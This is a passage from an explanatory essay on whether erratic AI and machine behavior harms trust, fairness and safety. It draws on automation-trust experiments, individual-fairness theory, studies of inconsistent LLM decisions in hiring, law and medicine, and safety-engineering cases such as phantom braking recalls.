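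Lee and See add that good trust is specific, meaning it differs between parts of a system and changes with the system's performance. Erratic behavior makes such trust harder to develop, because people can't learn which tasks to trust an agent with if it fails on different ones each time.

Researchers often measure trust by asking people about it, which can mislead. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describe an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's stated trust without a matching change in their behavior. They recommend that designers try to calibrate behavior rather than stated trust.

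### Does trust begin with predictability?

The psychologist Bonnie Muir adapted to machines a theory of how trust develops in close relationships. People first trust a partner because they can predict what the partner will do. Later they see the partner as dependable, and eventually they have faith that the partner will act well even in new situations. If trust in machines grows the same way, erratic behavior should damage it most at the start, when predictability is people's only basis for trust.

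Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested Muir's prediction about how trust develops, using a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Operators had to pasteurize the milk without burning it, and they could control the pump by hand or leave it on automatic. Faith best predicted their overall trust at first, then dependability, and later predictability, which was the reverse of the order Muir had expected.

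Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of its work, so their early trust rested on its purpose. Lee and See argue that people generally base trust on whatever information they have about a machine's performance, how it works and why someone built it. Trust with several of these foundations is harder to shake. A new chatbot user who knows the company's reputation may therefore forgive an early contradiction more easily than one who doesn't.

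The reversed order has not held up well either. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and tested 12 male students in Japan. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. In a later group of engineering students, dependability was the best predictor at every stage except one, where faith was the best. FORRT's catalog of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists the attempt to repeat the original study as failed.

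These experiments can't establish the order, because the original had only six participants and Lee's first analysis used only nine of the 12. Participants' ratings of predictability and dependability were also sometimes so closely related that the analysis could barely separate them. But none of the experiments found that trust begins with predictability.

### Errors that vary and errors that stay the same

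Unpredictability could still damage trust, even if trust doesn't begin with predictability. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered operators' trust, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators trusted an accurate pump most, a pump with a constant error less, and a pump with a variable error least. Lee and See conclude from this and later work that a small fault with unpredictable results can hurt trust more than a large, constant one.

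One reason is that people can work around a constant error. If a pump always runs 10% too fast, an operator who wants 20 liters per second can ask for about 18.2. Nobody can correct in advance for a pump that sometimes runs a little fast and sometimes a little slow. People will even rely on faulty automation, as long as they learned about the fault beforehand.

Lee tested nine versions of the plant. The pump could run at exactly the requested rate, run 10% too fast, or vary at random around that rate with a standard deviation of 2%. The display could be accurate, read 10% too high, or vary at random. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with the accurate display, 79 with the constant error and 75 with the random error. Only the difference between the accurate and random displays was statistically significant.

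Errors in the pump itself had no significant effect on overall trust. Yet when the pump steadily ran 10% too fast, participants successfully pasteurized about 91% of the milk, compared with about 95% for the other pumps. An erratic display did lower trust, although display errors had no significant effect on output. This supports Muir and Moray's finding that trust can fall when performance doesn't. The later group of students also trusted the plant less when its display varied at random. The catalog's verdict of "failed" is too sweeping for this part of the study.

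An operator can reasonably trust a plant less when its gauge jumps around, since the operator needs the gauge to know what is happening. It would be a mistake to lose trust in things unrelated to the gauge. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. It is less clear where a chatbot's components begin and end. Someone who catches a chatbot contradicting itself about history might reasonably doubt its answers about chemistry, or might stop trusting its spelling corrections for no good reason.

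Steady behavior doesn't guarantee trust. In *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion*, Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues had 25 people assemble cardboard sandwiches while a robot arm poured imaginary seasoning over them. In one version the robot ignored the person and followed the same path at the same speed every time. In another it backed off briefly when a collision was possible and then waited. People rated their trust at 2.63 out of 5 for the robot that ignored them and 3.31 for the one that backed off, although they rated the two about equally predictable.

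The robot that backed off had a good reason to stop, so it was not erratic. Participants trusted it more than the robot that ignored them, even though the second robot moved uniformly and one participant preferred being ignored because it was easier to tell what would happen next. The robot that backed off was also slower, taking about 125 seconds to finish, compared with 80 for the other.

### When steady automation makes people careless

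Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that variation in automation's reliability can make people safer. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulator. In the main one, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored a set of gauges for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching the automation's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied.

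The team had described the design the year before in a report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). They tested 24 adults in four 30-minute sessions, each divided into three 10-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions per block. In the constant-reliability group, the automation caught 14 malfunctions in every block for half of the people and 9 for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it switched between 9 and 14 from one block to the next. In both groups, the automation therefore caught an average of 11.5 malfunctions per block, or about 72%.

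The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, before any change in reliability, but they did in all 11 later blocks. After the fourth block, the people with variable reliability caught more than 80% of the failures, while the others kept catching few. The more vigilant group did not steer or manage fuel significantly worse.

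In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off without warning to simulate a total breakdown. People who were used to constant reliability began to detect more malfunctions, but they never caught up with the other group because they were still in the habit of not looking.

People could easily miss a malfunction without realizing it, because the green "OK" light stayed on and the simulator fixed the fault by itself if nobody responded within 10 seconds. Someone who had stopped watching the gauges got little evidence that they should start again. Lee and See describe the same loop more generally, in which people watch a trusted machine less, so they see fewer of its faults and keep trusting it.

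These results are the best evidence that inconsistency can improve reliance, but they don't show that erratic behavior generally does. Even the "constant" automation, whose failure rate stayed the same, was erratic from one malfunction to the next. At its lower setting it missed 7 out of 16 malfunctions, and participants had no obvious way to tell which ones it would miss.

The formula from the shock experiment, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how uncertain each case was, where *p* is the chance that the automation catches a malfunction. Uncertainty was 0.246 at the lower setting and 0.109 at the higher one. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of automation failures that people caught at the two settings, although people with the less reliable automation should have caught a larger share if unpredictable failures kept them alert. A change in the failure rate seems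 to have kept people alert instead. A supervisor may therefore become as inattentive with an AI agent that fails at random on a steady 10% of its tasks as with one that always fails on the same kind of task.

The lack of a difference also bears on whether "complacency" is a fair word. Lee and See mention the view that people who stop watching may be sensibly balancing the effort of watching against the chance of a failure. On that view, people would watch automation that misses seven malfunctions every ten minutes more closely than automation that misses two. If they did so here, it didn't help them catch a larger share of the missed malfunctions.

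Lee and See report a related experiment in which the automation's reliability was constant. People with more complacent attitudes toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those with less complacent attitudes caught 18.7%. So the careless people weren't simply the ones who trusted machines most, and people who are inclined to trust may also be better at noticing when they shouldn't.

The effect depends on how much else people have to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants whose only task was watching the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also reports that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The lesson therefore applies better to a manager who supervises several AI agents while answering email than to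 a programmer who reads every line of one agent's code.

Designers can keep people alert without making a machine's reliability fluctuate. In another flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people took over the monitoring for 10 minutes and were then much better at catching the automation's failures.

### Inconsistency that nobody sees

In all of these experiments, one person watched one machine long enough to notice how it behaved. Chatbot users often ask a question once and leave, so they may not see the inconsistency that might make them more careful.

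Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The steady one always gets the same 80% right and the rest wrong, while the erratic one has an 80% chance of being right each time it answers any question. A user asks each chatbot the same question twice, in separate conversations.

The steady chatbot repeats itself, so the user learns nothing from the second answer, which still has an 80% chance of being right. The erratic chatbot contradicts itself 32% of the time. When that happens, the two answers are equally likely to be right, and the user knows to look elsewhere. When its two answers agree, they are right 94% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in only 4%.

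The erratic chatbot is therefore safer for someone who asks twice and checks any contradiction. The steady one may even do harm, because a user who takes repetition as confirmation will become more confident in its mistakes. However, someone who throws out contradictory answers without checking them gains much less, because half of the first answers they discard would have been right.

If 1,000 people each ask the erratic chatbot once whether two medicines are safe to take together, about 200 get the wrong answer. The wrong answers look just like the right ones, and these people get no warning because the inconsistency shows up only when different users' answers are compared. The differing responses about Richard Feynman's birthplace were a harmless example of this.

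A chatbot's operator may be able to see inconsistency that its users can't. An airline with complete records could discover that its agent decides identical refund requests differently, while each customer knows about only one decision. Operators can also detect inconsistency by asking a model the same question several times and flagging any disagreement. With the imaginary erratic chatbot, asking one extra time would flag 80% of its wrong answers, but also 20% of its right ones. Because it gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones, half of the flagged answers would be right.

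It is unclear how people would respond to such flags. The flight-simulator results suggest that some would pay closer attention, and the pasteurization results suggest that others would lose trust even if the chatbot's overall record was good. A flag that identifies what to check is more useful than a general warning to be careful, because users can then do something other than give up on the chatbot.

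Visible inconsistency can't protect everyone, even in principle. A passenger in a self-driving car may see it hesitate at one junction and speed through the next, but a pedestrian who meets the car once sees only one maneuver.

### Is lost trust a harm?

One version of the causal claim is that erratic behavior does harm by destroying trust. This is true only if erratic behavior reduces trust, the loss of trust changes what people do, and the change leaves them worse off.

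The evidence is reasonably good for the first step, at least for errors people can see, and mixed for the second. Muir and Moray found a strong correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. In Lee's first group the correlation was only 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in how long people left the pump on automatic.

The third step depends on what people do instead. Suppose someone completes 80% of tasks successfully without help. If a machine would succeed on 95%, giving it up costs them 15 successes in every 100 tasks. If the machine would succeed on only 70%, giving it up gains them 10. The machine may have been equally erratic in both cases, and the person may have lost the same amount of trust. (The sum is different if the machine's failures are much worse than the person's, or if doing the work by hand takes much longer.)

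Losing trust in a machine is therefore harmful only if the machine deserved that trust, and otherwise it is beneficial. A machine with a consistent fault can do more damage than an erratic one, because people may keep relying on it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* would have been better off if their navigation system had made them suspicious.

Lost trust can keep doing harm after the fault that caused it is fixed. Lee and See point out that people who take over from an automatic system can no longer observe how well it works, so they may not find out when it improves. They also report that people trust and use automation less if it started out unreliable, even after it has improved. A company may therefore lose years of useful help from an agent that behaves erratically in its first month, even if engineers fix it in the second.

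Misplaced trust can last in the same way, since people who stop checking a machine rarely see it fail. In both cases, the harm comes from people acting on a mistaken view of the machine. People who judge an erratic machine correctly, and rely on it only as much as its reliability justifies, are not harmed by trusting it less, though they might still want a better one.

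## Is it unfair to treat like cases differently?

Someone who trusts an erratic machine exactly as much as it deserves may still have a complaint about how it treats them. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three of five attempts. If 1,000 customers each send that request once and the agent refunds 600 of them, what can the other 400 object to?

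Suppose an airline refunds 600 of 1,000 customers in the same position and refuses the other 400. Whether this is unfair depends on the airline's policy. If the policy promises all of them a refund, the airline owes the 400 money, and they would have the same complaint if it had refused everyone. If the policy promises nothing and the airline has set aside enough for 600 goodwill refunds, it gave the right number, and 400 people had to go without. A refused customer can then only ask why someone else got the money.

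Algorithmic fairness researchers face the same two complaints in criminal justice. As *algorithmic fairness category error* explains, a defendant may complain of inconsistency because other defendants are treated better, or may object that the state gives no defendant what it owes them, which is not a complaint about consistency.

### Similar people, similar chances

The idea that fairness requires consistency is very old, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links its modern version to Aristotle. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical condition. They treat a decision procedure as something that gives each person a set of chances, such as a 60% chance of a refund and a 40% chance of a refusal. The procedure is fair if, for every two people *x* and *y*,

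D(M*x*, M*y*) ≤ d(*x*, *y*)

Here d(*x*, *y*) is how much the two people differ in ways that matter to the decision, from 0 to 1. M*x* and M*y* are the chances that the procedure gives them, and D is the distance between those chances. One way to measure D is to add the differences in the probability of each outcome and halve the total. If one customer has a 60% chance of a refund and another has 50%, D is (0.1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.1. This meets the condition only if the customers differ by at least 0.1.

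The refund agent passes because two customers with identical requests each have a 60% chance of a refund. An agent that gave everyone a 50% chance would also pass, even though half of the customers would get a refund and half would not.

A sharp cutoff fails. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 700, and each point counts as a difference of 0.01. An applicant with 700 is certain to get a loan and one with 699 is certain not to, so D is 1, a hundred times the limit. To pass, the bank would have to raise the chance of a loan gradually, for example from 0% at a score of 650 to 100% at 750. A rule without randomness can pass only if any two people it treats differently are as different as the scale allows.

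Under this notion of fairness, run-to-run variation is therefore acceptable, but input sensitivity is unfair. If the agent approves 90% of requests that mention a "refund" and 40% of those that ask for "my money back", D is 0.5 even though the customers don't differ in any relevant way.

Meeting the condition is not enough to make a procedure fair. Dwork and colleagues note that a procedure can always meet it by giving everyone the same chances, so a bank that tossed a coin for every applicant, solvent or bankrupt, would pass. They use the condition as a constraint and look for the procedure that best serves the decision-maker within it. Someone also has to choose a measure of how different any two people are, which they call one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might propose the measure and leave it open to public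 debate.

The condition may also be too strict about cutoffs. Many applicants would prefer the bank's cutoff to a gradual lottery, because they can look up their score and know whether they qualify. The condition compares only applicants' chances, so it doesn't account for this predictability.

### Identical cases in hiring, law and medicine

Current language models give different decisions on identical cases. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score 572 CVs against job descriptions, seven times each, and shortlisted the top five candidates for each job. Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are general language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which choose between fixed answers without writing text.

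The team compared each run's shortlist with the five candidates who had the highest average scores. In a separate test, they added a name, or a line stating the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, and checked whether shortlisted candidates fell off the list.

| Model | Candidates missing from a typical rerun's shortlist | Candidates who fell off after the added name or line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
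| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly one of the five places depended on which run was used. Some of this comes from ties, because the language models used coarser scores. The columns also aren't strictly comparable, since a rerun rescored every candidate, while the other test rescored one at a time.

Laya gave exactly the same scores every time, but it dropped up to a quarter of its shortlisted candidates when their CVs included a few extra words that should not matter. Under Dwork and colleagues' condition, this is harder to defend than variation that gives everyone with the same CV the same chance.

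Run-to-run variation can also hide discrimination. Ul Haq and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of demographic cues on the language models' scores, but so much noise would make a small bias hard to detect. Noise can be mistaken for bias, too. *HALF* (2025) reports that models changed 9.1% to 37% of hiring decisions when only demographic cues changed, but some of those decisions might have changed on a rerun with identical inputs.

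*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) asked three models which side should win in 500 US appeals cases that had divided the judges, putting each case to each model 20 times. Even at a temperature of zero, Claude 3.5 contradicted itself on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Newer models have since replaced these three, and the cases were chosen to be hard. Still, a legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the models had weighed the arguments differently.

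That would not satisfy the losing side, though it may sound reassuring. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him permanently. Someone who lost a case decided by a model would at least receive a reasoned opinion, but running the model again could have produced an equally good opinion for the other side, so the reasons don't explain why this party lost.

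In medical tests, consistency varies a great deal between systems. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested ways of using language models to decide how urgently patients need care. A version that searched the web changed its answer between runs in 13 of 50 scenarios, while one that followed written guidelines matched the reference level of urgency on all ten runs in 47 of the 50. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models that acted on patient records. At an ordinary temperature, the larger model placed different orders across five identical runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 28 of those tasks, it recorded a different code, value or dose. The team warns that these rates don't generalize to other models.

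How patients speak can matter too. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote medical cases in a more emotional or more hesitant tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender. They kept only the cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after. Physicians' accuracy on those cases rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5's by 13.0. These are older models, but this is the kind of fault the similar-treatment condition is meant to rule out, because two equally sick patients would have different chances of good advice.

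Doctors also differ in their judgments. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that physicians' ratings varied more than language models' in every scenario. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 ethical dilemmas to 25 physicians and, ten times each, to 12 models. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, but the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Patients who asked the same model would therefore get much the same advice. Whether that is fairer than advice that varies by doctor depends on what happens to the patients the model advises badly.

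### Equally accurate models that disagree

A system can also be arbitrary even when its answers never vary. Suppose two screening programs are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree about 200 people. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models make different predictions about the same people. An employer who buys one of the programs will get the same answer about an applicant every time, but that answer may have depended on which program the employer happened to buy.

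Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They trained 100 simple models on different samples of COMPAS, a dataset about whether US defendants reoffend. When they compared the models' predictions for two people, all 100 agreed about one person but split about evenly over the other.

To measure this for everyone, the team used the probability that two randomly chosen models agree. If *B*₀ of *B* models predict one outcome and *B*₁ predict the other, the probability is

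1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1))

The score is about 0.5 when 100 models split evenly and 0.70 when they split 82 to 18. With a more complex kind of model, about half of the people in the COMPAS test scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so picking one model gave that quarter an essentially random prediction.

Cooper and colleagues propose training many models and making no prediction when too few agree. On an income dataset, the error rate was close to 40% for the people their method set aside and 8% for the rest, so it avoided many mistakes as well as much arbitrariness. But somebody still has to decide about the people it sets aside, who would make up almost half of the COMPAS dataset at a threshold of 0.75.

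### Is an arbitrary decision a wrong?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that, at least in hiring and lending, an arbitrary decision does not wrong anyone just by being arbitrary, though most people would feel wronged if they learned that they had missed out on a job because of a coin toss. They consider what a complaint about arbitrariness might mean and find that each version either fails or is really a complaint about something else.

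The applicant may mean that the decision was unpredictable. That matters if the employer announced its criteria and the applicant relied on them, but then the fault is a broken promise. The applicant may instead mean that the decision followed no rule, but a computer program does follow one. Most plausibly, the applicant means that the decision was unreasonable because it didn't serve even the employer's own aims. A lender that rejects good borrowers, for example, loses money. But it has no duty to borrowers to be good at making money, so its incompetence doesn't wrong them.

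Creel and Hellman give a similar answer to the demand that like cases get like treatment. People are alike only with respect to some purpose. Two applicants may be equally good at assembling furniture and very unequal at basketball. If a program meant to find good assemblers picks one and rejects the other, it is worse at its job than it could be, which is the complaint about incompetence again. (They agree that rejecting someone because of their race is wrong, but the fault there is a bad reason, not the lack of a good one.)

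This answer seems to conflate two complaints. A rejected applicant may be saying that the employer owed both applicants equal consideration, not that it should have served its own interests better. An employer could fail to give equal consideration without harming its own interests. Creel and Hellman could ask where that duty comes from when a private employer is free to hire whom it likes. Their argument is weaker for institutions that lack this freedom. A court owes each party a judgment on the merits, and an airline with a published refund policy has told its customers what to expect.

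Creel and Hellman's view changes when one system makes decisions for a whole industry. An applicant rejected under one employer's eccentric rule loses one job, but if every employer uses the same program, the same flaw can shut that applicant out of a career. Creel and Hellman think such exclusion needs a justification whether or not the program is arbitrary, and that there is no justification when it is arbitrary.

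The effect can be large even if the number of opportunities stays the same. Suppose ten employers each interview 20% of a group of equally qualified applicants. If they choose independently, about 11% of applicants get no interviews, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. If all ten use one program that always picks the same people, 80% get none.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor. Buying from different vendors may not help enough, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Chandak and colleagues raise a similar concern about medicine, where one widely used model would spread its values to large numbers of patients. On this argument, making a system more consistent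 can make it less fair to the people it repeatedly misjudges.

### Randomizing on purpose

Jain and colleagues conclude that institutions should often use lotteries to hand out scarce goods. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, which fairness requires others to respect. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright ignores the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome adds that a slightly weaker claim should not reduce a patient's chance to nothing, so he favors lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

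For example, if claims depend on the chance of surviving after a transplant, patients with chances of 51% and 49% would get almost equal odds of receiving one. But Jain and colleagues take seriously Brad Hooker's objection that if the chances were 99% and 1%, the second patient would occasionally win, which seems very unfair to the first.

Their compromise is to randomize only near the cutoff. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, the top 125 might get places outright, and the next 250 would enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 125 places. This replaces the jump from certain success to certain failure with two jumps of roughly half the size, so it also comes closer to satisfying Dwork and colleagues' condition.

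The lottery sacrifices little accuracy when predictions are poor anyway. Jain and colleagues tested it on Swiss data about unemployed people, where the goal was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Only about 63% of the people whom the models ranked highest were out of work that long, and the partial lottery lowered the figure by less than one percentage point. In a simulation with more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom everyone rejected fell by more than 20%, while the expected benefit fell by 2%.

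They also suggest setting the lottery odds by predictive multiplicity, which relying on a single model would hide. If 11 models all put someone in the top group, that person gets a place. If only some do, the person enters the lottery, with better odds the more models chose them.

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because defendants don't compete for a limited supply of acquittals. The same reasoning excludes refunds the airline has promised.

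### Is hidden variation a lottery?

If lotteries can be fair, someone might defend an erratic hiring model as an accidental lottery. GPT-6 Luna does give borderline candidates a chance they wouldn't get from a steadier model, and if every employer used it, fewer people might be left off every shortlist.

But nobody chose the odds in this accidental lottery, so they may have little to do with how strong anyone's claim is. Jain and colleagues make this point about human inconsistency. They reject it as a substitute for a deliberate lottery because social biases concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalized groups. A model that responds to patients' tone might similarly concentrate bad outcomes on people who write in a certain way.

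Hidden variation also favors people who ask again. A customer who accepts the imaginary refund agent's first answer has a 60% chance of approval. Sending the same request twice raises the chance of at least one approval to 84%, and sending it three times raises it to about 94%. The organizer of a deliberate lottery can limit each person to one ticket, but an airline that doesn't know its agent's decisions vary by chance has no reason to limit repeat requests.

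Erratic decisions can also mislead the people they go against. Someone who loses an announced draw knows that the result was not a judgment of them. A rejected job applicant who reads that their experience was "not a close enough match" may spend a year retraining, when running the same screening again would have put them on the shortlist.

Announcing the variation would end the deception, and limiting customers to one request would stop them from gaming it. If the airline also checked that the odds were equal, its 600 goodwill refunds would be hard to tell apart from a fair lottery, although the agent would be as variable as before. Announcements don't help where people are entitled to a decision on the merits, because a judge who decides a case by coin toss hasn't judged it, even if the toss was announced in advance.

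The principle of like treatment faces a harder test when nobody loses anything they should have had. Suppose the airline owes no refunds and never meant to give any, but its agent pays 600 of the 1,000 customers by mistake. Taking the money back would restore equal treatment, but it would leave 600 people worse off and nobody better off. Anyone who thinks the other 400 still have a complaint believes that unequal treatment is bad even when nobody loses anything by it, and the intrinsic claim needs a principle of that sort. That principle still wouldn't cover the twitching arm in its sealed room, because the arm isn't treating anyone better or worse than anyone else.

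## Do safety authorities act on erratic behavior before anyone is hurt?

Safety authorities' job is to prevent accidents, so they have to act on dangerous conditions before anybody gets hurt. Erratic behavior may or may not be one of those conditions.

In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized, and 193 people died. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, notes in *Engineering a Safer World* that a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge a few years earlier with its bow doors open and arrived without incident.

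Safety engineers call the open doors a hazard, meaning a state of a system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. An accident is an unplanned event that causes an unacceptable loss. Both ships had the hazard, but only the *Herald* had an accident. A defect is a fault in the product, and it may or may not create a hazard. The lack of a light in the *Herald*'s wheelhouse to show the captain whether the doors were open was a dangerous defect, while a scratch on the doors would have been harmless.

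### Reliable machines can be dangerous

Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule for years while releasing poison into the air is reliable but unsafe. Operators can also be unreliable but safe, as when they prevent an accident by departing from the official procedure.

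Improving reliability or safety can make the other worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be greater. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Reliability in this sense differs from consistency, since a smoke alarm that never goes off is consistent but unreliable. The argument also applies to consistency, though, because the polluting plant may do the same thing every day without protecting anybody. An erratic machine can also be safe if something else limits the damage, as when a twitching robot arm works inside a locked cage. Leveson's explanation is that safety is a property of the whole system and can't be judged from one component.

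### Erratic failure as an engineering category

The standard classification of failures in dependability engineering includes a category called "erratic failure". A failure is a departure from correct service, and it may affect the content of what a system delivers, the timing, or both. When both are wrong, it is a halt failure if the system has stopped and an erratic failure if the system is still running. The usual example of an erratic failure is "babbling", in which a component keeps sending messages with the wrong content at the wrong times.

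This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "erratic". A chatbot that promptly gives a different answer each time has the timing right, so only its wrong answers would be failures, and they would be failures of content.

The classification grades severity separately, so an erratic failure, which may be minor or catastrophic, is still a failure when nobody gets hurt. Engineers sometimes design systems to fail only in specified ways, such as going silent or holding one output instead of sending erratic values. If a car's cruise control switches itself off, the driver has to take over, but cruise control that keeps changing speed at random is harder to deal with, even if the driver eventually gets it under control.

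If the twitching arm's job is only to deliver the cup, it has not failed. Pan and colleagues argue that for AI systems, failure must include unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. They would count a correct answer from invalid reasoning as a failure. They also require that repeated runs not contradict each other when the system claims to be certain. On their account, a system behaves reliably when it recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the question to a person.

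### Why regulators ask for determinism

Aviation and nuclear regulators require critical software to behave consistently, even though consistency doesn't guarantee safety. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, and the aviation standard DO-178C calls for extensive testing to verify that its outputs are consistent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets response times for digital computers in reactors, and a standard for nuclear plants requires safety systems to activate reproducibly within tight time limits. Manufacturers and operators must meet such requirements whether or not an accident has happened.

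These demands fit Leveson's argument if regulators want determinism because of the evidence it makes possible. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by flying alone, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, which would take one aircraft flying nonstop about 340,000 years. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on analysis and on tests whose results stay valid. Passing a test once shows that the software will pass it again only if the software always responds to the same input in the same way.

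Even when a system is deterministic, authorities and companies don't always act on the warnings they get. Leveson describes an Airbus A300 that crashed on its approach to Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people. The design of its flight control software contributed to the crash. After earlier incidents, a bulletin had recommended modifying the computers but hadn't required it, because nobody had officially named the computer problem as a cause of those incidents. The airline decided to delay the change until the computers next needed repair.

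Regulators would struggle to apply the same methods to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the classical definition of reliability requires an agreed definition of failure, a known range of demands and specified operating conditions. An agent that can visit any web page and receive any instruction in ordinary language has none of these. Pan and colleagues add that a change to a model, its instructions or its tools may invalidate the evidence from earlier tests. An agent might therefore need new tests far more often than an aircraft.

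### When some results are safe and others are not

A simulation may show that a nuclear plant stays within safe limits at the expected temperature and pressure. The real values will differ slightly, so engineers may rerun the simulation many times with a range of nearby inputs. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) argues that if some inputs in the range give safe results and others give unsafe ones, engineers should regard the whole range as unsafe.

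This makes sense when operators can't choose where in the range they will be. Suppose a plant is safe below 300 degrees and unsafe above that. Operators who know this and can keep the temperature below 300 can treat the lower part of the range as safe, but a safe result at 299 degrees is little reassurance if they can't control the temperature that precisely.

The two agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, but the owner of the steady one can keep it to tasks it handles safely, much as a plant's operators can stay below the limit. The erratic agent has no such safe set of tasks, so if its failures are dangerous, the rule counts heavily against it.

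Pál and Makai also calculate how much assurance successful runs provide. If 297 runs with randomly varied inputs all stay within the limits, there is about a 95% probability that at least 99% of possible runs would too. If one run breaks the limits, engineers need 472 runs in total for the same assurance.

Checking several outputs separately can make a system look safer than it is. In one simulated example, two quantities each broke their limit in 2 of 100 runs, but in different runs, so 4 runs were unsafe. With 95% confidence, each quantity stays within its own limit in at least 93.8% of runs, but the figure for both staying within their limits in the same run is only 91.1%.

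Taken literally, the rule would classify nearly every machine as unsafe, because machines are usually dangerous under some conditions. Pál and Makai allow for this by treating safety as a matter of probability, so engineers can claim only that a system is safe to a stated level. More importantly for erratic behavior, the rule covers unsafe results rather than variation, so a range of outputs is safe if every output stays within the limits, however much they vary.

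### Cars that brake without warning

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has recently investigated several cases of cars braking for no good reason, usually without causing a crash.

Braking increases the risk to people behind a car, which is usually justified if it helps the car avoid an obstacle. If there is no obstacle, they face that extra risk and nobody benefits. They probably didn't choose to travel near an automated car, and they can't see any reason to prepare for a stop.

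Suppose a car slows by 15 mph, or 6.7 meters per second, and the driver behind brakes just as hard 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by about 10 meters, the change in speed multiplied by the delay. At 65 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 58 meters and will be fine, but one half a second behind has less than 15 meters and will come very close. If the first car brakes to a stop, anyone less than 1.5 seconds behind will hit it.

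| Case | Vehicles | Crashes | Injuries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, false emergency braking (2021) | 11,704 | None known | None known | Recall |
| Tesla, "phantom braking" (2022–2026) | 695,000 | 0 | 0 | Closed without action |
| Cruise, hard braking (2022–2024) | 1,194 | 10 | 4 | Recall |
| Zoox, hard braking (2024–2025) | 258 | 4 | 3 | Recall |

A Tesla recall is the clearest example of a company acting before anyone was hurt. Late on October 23, 2021, Tesla released new software to a limited group of drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" features. By the next morning, some had reported false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the problem to two computer chips that could lose contact when one of them came out of a low-power state. The neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran "less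 consistently than expected", and the car could misjudge the speed of other vehicles.

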